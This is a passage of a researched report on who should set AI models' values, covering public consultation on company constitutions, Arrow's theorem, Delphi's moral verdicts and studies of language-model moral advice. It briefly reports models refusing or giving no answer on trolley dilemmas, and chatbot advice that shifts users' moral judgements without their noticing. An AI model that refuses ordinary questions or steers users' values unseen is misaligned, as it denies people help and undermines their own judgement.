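Two of the fifteen people listed as outside reviewers of Anthropic's constitution were Catholic clergymen (Willison, 2026). Reviewers like these can bring expertise that a random sample lacks, but the company chose them and they don't represent anyone else.

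The consultation advertised in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* improved on the earlier experiments in one way, by letting people comment on the text itself before the company used it in training. Anthropic's participants in 2023 never voted on the finished constitution, and OpenAI's saw sample responses instead of the Model Spec. It is still unclear whether the comments make any difference, because Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a revised version as of early December 2026.

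### Why counting votes involves a value choice

Even a company that wanted to do what the public asked would have to decide how to combine people's views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. The group-aware measure softens this by giving each of the two groups a strong influence, but it protects only groups whose votes differ enough for the software to detect them. A small minority, such as blind users, could be scattered across both groups and outvoted in each.

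Sometimes there isn't a majority view to follow. Suppose the public is considering three rules for how a chatbot should respond when a user asks which side is right in a political dispute. Under rule A, the chatbot explains both sides; under rule B, it gives its own view; and under rule C, it declines to answer. Three equally large groups rank the rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
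|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

These are all reasonable opinions. Group 2, for instance, might think that false balance is worse than silence. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever rule the company adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative.

The company could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining rule. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, the final winner is A, and if it is between A and C, the final winner is B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

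Giving points doesn't solve the problem either. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the rules tie at three points each. If a moderator removes C from the ballot, A beats B by two groups to one, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that a cleverer way of counting can't remove all such problems. Suppose we want a method of combining people's rankings to meet these conditions:

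- It always produces a consistent group ranking, with no cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With at least two voters and three or more options, no method can meet all of the conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the cycle shows, and the points system fails the third. Organisers have to decide which condition to give up, and they can't work out from the rankings which one matters least.

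The theorem doesn't make every vote arbitrary. Cycles may never arise if people's opinions line up along a single scale, such as from more to less cautious. Organisers can also collect ratings, which indicate how strongly people feel, but they then have to decide whether one person's 10 out of 10 means the same as another's.

Collective Constitutional AI avoided cycles by having people vote on each statement separately. These voters never had to say which of two good principles mattered more, whereas participants in the lung exercise compared goals in pairs. The public's constitution could therefore contain principles that conflict in practice, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

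### Gabriel's case for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection without first settling their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral principles. A company that trained its models on a single moral theory would impose that theory on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel's position resembles Estlund's argument that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others.

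People can accept the same principle for different reasons. A Christian might want a chatbot never to humiliate its users because everyone is made in God's image, and a utilitarian might want the same because humiliation causes suffering. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for overlap between existing moral views, for example in human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and the third is to combine people's views through a democratic process.

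People may agree on a principle only because it is vague. Nearly everyone wants an honest chatbot, but some would still want it to tell a kind lie about a bad poem. OpenAI says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, so its Model Spec tells models to be polite without telling white lies. A rule this specific gives people something definite to accept or reject, but fewer will accept it.

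Some people care more about truth than about fair terms. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may see a neutral chatbot as complicit. Gabriel's approach can't completely satisfy that person, but someone with the opposite conviction could also demand that the chatbot take their side, and neither would accept the other's rules.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the best principles are likely to come from fair social deliberation and to have people's active endorsement. The experiments so far fall short of this because participants in Anthropic's project voted on each other's statements but couldn't discuss them, and neither company asked participants to endorse the final rules.

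### Consultation without binding power

Even if Gabriel is right, a critic could still object that the companies remain in charge, because they decide when to consult, what to ask and whether to act on the answers. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the provider, not the people it surveyed, makes the final decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council similarly could influence the welfare software but couldn't stop it.

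Belshaw, who writes the blog Open Thinkering, worries that well-written company constitutions make private control seem normal. If companies appear to govern AI responsibly, it becomes harder to argue for democratic institutions that could hold them to account. Belshaw draws on the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argues that an AI system's authority needs the support of a political community and that abstract principles can't replace that support.

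Anthropic says in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that public input increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claims about representation and transparency are fair, since a thousand outsiders took part and the organisers published the data and their own doubts. The claim about accountability is weaker, because participants could do nothing if Anthropic ignored them.

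OpenAI argues that publishing its rules helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intended, and says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. It also argues that making a model more intelligent won't determine which ethical trade-offs it should make, so people will still need written rules that they can debate. This is a good argument for making the rules public, but it doesn't show that the company should have the final say over them.

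OpenAI also lets users personalise its models, on the grounds that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. This works well for matters such as tone, but does little for people affected by someone else's use of a model, such as a voter who receives tailored propaganda or a claimant whose council uses a chatbot to draft refusals.

Giving participants binding power would raise another problem, because a thousand Americans have no more right than a company to set rules for users in India. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent even the US public. A binding vote could also approve something whose dangers participants could not have foreseen.

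Some options fall between a survey and a binding vote. A company could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that reaches a certain level of support, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. It could then take that reason back to the participants and let an outside panel decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI took a step in this direction by explaining why it turned down tailored political content, but nobody outside the company could overrule it.

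## Models that give moral verdicts: Delphi and later experiments

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to help with written rules. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, took its moral standard from a large collection of people's moral judgements. Researchers trained a model called Delphi on these judgements, and the institute put it online in October 2021. Anyone could type in a situation and get a verdict. The verdict on "helping a friend" was "it's good", and on "helping a friend spread fake news" it was "it's bad".

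### How Delphi learned

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi by taking a language model that already had some training in common-sense questions and training it further on 1.7 million examples, each pairing a situation with a judgement (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the examples came from a dataset called Social Chemistry, whose compilers had collected situations from sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Paid online workers then wrote short rules about the situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

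Most of the 1.7 million examples are variations on a much smaller set of rules. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules, which the team turned into roughly 1.45 million examples, about five per rule, by adding context, rephrasing them as questions and reversing some of the judgements.

The method follows John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for patterns. One attraction was that it left less room for the researchers' own values, but they still had to choose the data. One of their sources deliberately left out divisive subjects such as capital punishment. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the workers were mostly educated white Americans.

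Many of the judgements weren't clearly moral ones either. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require, and counts only the last as ethical. Jiang and colleagues reply that recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral and social norms. That is a fair defence of the data as a picture of everyday norms, but it is less useful to anyone who wants a standard for serious decisions, where the difference between rude and wrong matters.

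### What 92.8 per cent measured

The team's headline result was that Delphi was right 92.8 per cent of the time. They tested it on 1,000 unseen descriptions of situations and 1,000 unseen statements to agree or disagree with. Three online workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 91.2 per cent on the situations and 94.3 per cent on the statements, and the headline figure is the average of the two.

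In a stricter test, Delphi had to classify an action as good, bad or a matter of individual discretion. It matched the workers' label 80.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers merged "good" with "discretionary", the figure rose to 93.5 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 40.6 per cent on the stricter test and 66.1 per cent on the merged one, so Delphi had learned a lot. But merging the labels removes the distinction between conduct worth encouraging and conduct that is merely allowed.

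Delphi could also adjust its verdicts to some changes of context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It was right on 88.7 per cent of the 259 situations the team wrote to test this ability. General-purpose models did worse than Delphi on the main test. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples to follow and 82.8 per cent with 30, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples.

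### Failures under rewording

Small changes of wording could still reverse a verdict. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, its default verdict, although many people there consider it unclean.

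The researchers tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which produced 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of all the statements, but with about 6 per cent of those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people "should have" the right, overall disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated statements about rights as descriptions of actual conditions.

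Members of the public found worse examples within days. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The website soon carried a disclaimer, and then required users to accept terms before asking anything.

The team later retrained Delphi on corrected answers to questions from the public, which roughly halved its disagreement with the human rights statements. A second version combined Delphi with the philosopher Bernard Gert's principles, such as "do not kill", and did better on hostile questions but slightly worse on ordinary ones. Both repairs depended on a standard that people already held, and by which they judged Delphi wrong when it approved of genocide that created jobs.

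Delphi's developers never proposed that people should obey it. They compared it to an opinion survey, which records people's beliefs without endorsing them, and wrote in 2025 that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide". The comparison is only partly convincing, because a survey shows how many people hold a view and who they were, while Delphi gave answers such as "it's wrong", which most readers would take as a verdict.

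### When a majority is good evidence

Agreement with people is evidence of being right only if the people are right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* approaches this through the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each person, judging independently, finds it with probability $p$. A majority of three people is then correct with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

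If $p$ is 0.7, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time, which is better than any one member. If $p$ is 0.4, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse. Adding more people strengthens both effects.

This makes crowdsourcing most promising for easy cases, where ordinary people judge reliably. The paper argues that Delphi did use such cases, and that its trouble was picking out what mattered in a new one. A better model might therefore succeed where Delphi failed. But the theorem also assumes independent judgements, and people who grew up in the same society share many of their mistakes. If most of them share a prejudice, $p$ may be below one half on the questions where their society most needs correcting.

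### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

Later experiments tested whether people thought a model's moral advice was good, rather than whether it matched a label. The best known is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). In the first of its two studies, 501 participants rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements more highly than those of a representative sample of Americans.

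The second study used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred people rated his advice and that of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

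GPT-4o's training data might have included some of these columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to his style, and recruited academics and clergy as well as members of the public. People who didn't know the source chose the model's advice over Appiah's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so that result could easily be due to chance. When participants saw one piece of advice at a time, they rated the two sources about equally.

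Style may explain part of the preference in such studies. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates when they didn't know the source. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the way the model writes. Matching Appiah's style reduces this problem but may not remove it.

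Even so, the ratings are some evidence in the model's favor. As Moor argued, an adviser's reasons matter more where nobody can count correct answers, and the model's reasons satisfied educated readers. But these readers were judging advice on a stranger's problem and had nothing at stake. The studies didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice, so they can't show whether it led to better conduct.

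### Tests of agreement and consistency

A high correlation can make a model seem to agree with people more closely than it does. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlation was high, but the ratings clearly differed in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

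Correlation can hide such gaps because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three actions at −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them at −3, 0 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but if a company used the model's ratings to block everything below −2, it would block an action that people only mildly disliked.

Consistency is also a problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked two OpenAI models for advice on two standard dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

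| Advice | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Don't pull it | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Push the man | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| Don't push him | 89.0% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases the models gave no clear answer or refused. GPT-4o often gave opposite advice on the same question about the lever. A more consistent model wouldn't necessarily be better, since o1-mini's nearly uniform advice to pull the lever is no evidence that pulling it is right. But someone who switched between the two models would have received quite different moral advice from the same company.

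Rewording a question can also change a model's advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models prefer doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. They also favor one of the words "yes" and "no" over the other, a bias that people lack. A model with this bias can give contradictory advice when asked "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

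The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The large difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini is a reason to test each new model rather than assume it does better.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey from 2026, reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models.

| What the researchers tested | Papers out of 69 |
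|---|---|
| Whether verdicts matched a reference answer | 52 |
| Whether the model gave reasons for its verdicts | 33 |
| Whether verdicts were consistent across similar or repeated cases | 28 |
| Whether users could steer the model towards a different moral outlook | 13 |
| Whether verdicts were within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model could tell when it needed more information | 3 |

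Nearly all the papers used short cases in which the morally important facts were already prominent. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. Someone reading a welfare file, by contrast, has to notice that a deposit might be a neighbour's money before asking whether it should count. None of the papers checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. Almost all the theories behind the tests came from Western philosophy and psychology, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would serve people elsewhere.

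Because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent, whether it can justify them, and whether its mistakes are understandable, rather than whether it finds a single correct answer. This is a better test, but passing it would show only that the model is competent. As with Moor's rule and Estlund's objection to rule by experts, the question of who had the right to give the model any power would remain.

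### Sparrow's argument that machines cannot be moral

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines can't be ethical. One of his objections, in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), is that engineers often treat ethics as whatever most people currently believe. The history of slavery shows that most people can be wrong. This is a strong objection to using a model like Delphi as a standard, and Delphi's developers largely accepted it.

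Sparrow's main argument applies even to a model that gives the right answer. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should go on treating his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father will probably live for another decade in worse health, but if it stops, his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on the work of ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments. He considers Brian sensible and Adam shallow, because anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, however good the advice was.

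Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can speak with an authority that someone glibly repeating the same words lacks. On this view, a machine can offer advice only as a book can, because it has no life that could give its words this authority.

The advice experiments give some reason to doubt this view, since readers who didn't know the source rated a model's advice about as highly as a respected philosopher's. Sparrow could reply that the readers weren't facing the dilemmas themselves, and that a newspaper column already lacks most of what makes a friend's advice valuable. He also accepts that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or suggest a new way to see a problem. These are good replies, but they concede a lot, because people get plenty of moral help from columns and books, and a model can apparently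 give that kind of help.

He is less convincing when he claims that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because we couldn't tell a wise one from a foolish one. We can tell a model that approves of genocide for the sake of jobs from one that doesn't, whatever we call the difference.

Sparrow holds that the designers or users of a system are responsible for its moral choices, and that this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high. His point about responsibility applies however much the models improve. It needs some adapting for organisations, since an official who sets a threshold for fraud investigations isn't in Adam's position, and a colleague could make the same decision. But officials who adopt a model's threshold have still chosen it, and they owe an explanation to the people it harms.

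### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Many people share some of Sparrow's unease. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* summarises research that Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published in 2018. Their participants objected to machines making life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They found a machine's decision less acceptable than a person's even when both led to a successful operation or missile strike. This seemed to be because they thought machines were less able to reason and couldn't feel. Giving the machine an emotional voice didn't reduce their objections.

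People did slightly prefer an expert machine to an average doctor. Many also accepted machines as advisers, though 32 per cent opposed even that.

Meincke and colleagues found that this reluctance depends partly on whether people have seen the advice. They divided 642 participants into three groups and showed each person five dilemmas from The Ethicist.

| What participants saw | Share preferring the human |
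|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The first group said whom they would like advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful, so some of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may come from the change of question. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the 7-point difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of knowing the source.

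This qualifies Bigman and Gray's findings without overturning them. Readers can ignore a letter of advice, so accepting one is very different from accepting a machine's decision about who gets surgery. Dillion worked with Gray on the study of The Ethicist, and the two sets of results are compatible because people can admire a model's reasoning and still not want it to make the decisions.

### The Habermas Machine

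A model can also draft a text for a group to approve. Google DeepMind researchers built such a model and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports the results of experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

Members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick the best. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it in response.

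In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer, and groups were less divided after the process.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. It also has the usual problems of counting opinions, since somebody had to choose the voting rule, and a statement may win support by being vague. Still, the participants had more control than Delphi's users. The material came from their own opinions, they could object to the draft, and the resulting statement of their views was not binding.

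Such a system could help with the value choices this report describes. For example, a city could use it to draft a position on which investigation errors are worse, based on what claimants and taxpayers wrote. The draft might leave out an awkward minority view, so participants would need to see the original opinions too.

### Adopting a model's values without noticing

A model's advice can change a standard even if nobody gives the model formal power. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports a 2023 experiment in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Both kinds of advice influenced participants' own judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect on them.

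Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe what could happen if many people relied on models in this way. Users may treat an answer as neutral information and adopt values that came from a company's training choices. If millions consult similar models, their decisions may become more alike. Later models will then learn from people influenced by earlier ones, so it will be hard to know what people would have thought without that influence.

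Suppose 100 towns must each decide whether a gift from a relative counts as income. If officials decide for themselves, perhaps 60 towns count gifts and 40 don't, and residents can compare the results and argue about them. If all the officials ask the same model and it classifies gifts as income, all 100 towns may count them. The country would then have a uniform rule that no legislature passed. If the provider released a model with a different tendency, the rule could change in every town, again without a vote.

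Nobody knows how common this is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure people's willingness to consult AI, or their own reports of using it, rather than whether they follow its advice in important decisions. They also note that AI advice can help people who can't afford a professional, and may show them options they hadn't considered. Books, films and neighbours have always changed moral standards without anyone deciding to change them. With AI models, though, a few companies may influence a very large number of private conversations, and one software update can change the advice in all of them.

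Researchers disagree about how to design an adviser with this in mind. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some hope for guidance free of human prejudice, while others want a system that asks questions and encourages users to reason for themselves. The second design gives users a better chance to notice a value they don't share. But questions can steer people too, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* says it is still unclear how a moral adviser could work without influencing people subconsciously. It also points out that engineers can test a cancer detection system for safety much more easily than a chatbot that acts as adviser, therapist and companion.

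### Advising, drafting and deciding

How much evidence a model needs depends on the power it gets. For example, a welfare office has to choose how sure it must be before it investigates someone.

Officials could use a model as an adviser, for example to list the harms of a needless investigation and check whether they have forgotten about people with no savings. High ratings from experts are a decent reason to try this, since officials can reject a bad suggestion. They should write down their own view first and consult more than one source, or they may not notice how much the model has influenced them.

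A model used for drafting could propose a threshold of 0.7, with reasons, for the council to vote on. The council would have the authority to decide, but it may see only the option in the draft. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that human approval becomes a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. Asking for three drafts, each based on a different view of which error is worse, would give councillors a real choice.

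If the model decides, its threshold takes effect without a vote. Agreement with the public, well-rated reasons and consistent answers would all help show whether it decides well, though the office would also need to test it on its own files, including their irrelevant detail. But these results couldn't show that claimants should have to accept the decision. They should have to accept it only if a body with authority over the office openly delegated the choice, limited it and could take it back, and if claimants could challenge the threshold itself before someone able to change it. A council that did all this would have settled most of the value choices when it wrote the limits, and could reasonably ask why it shouldn't set the threshold too.
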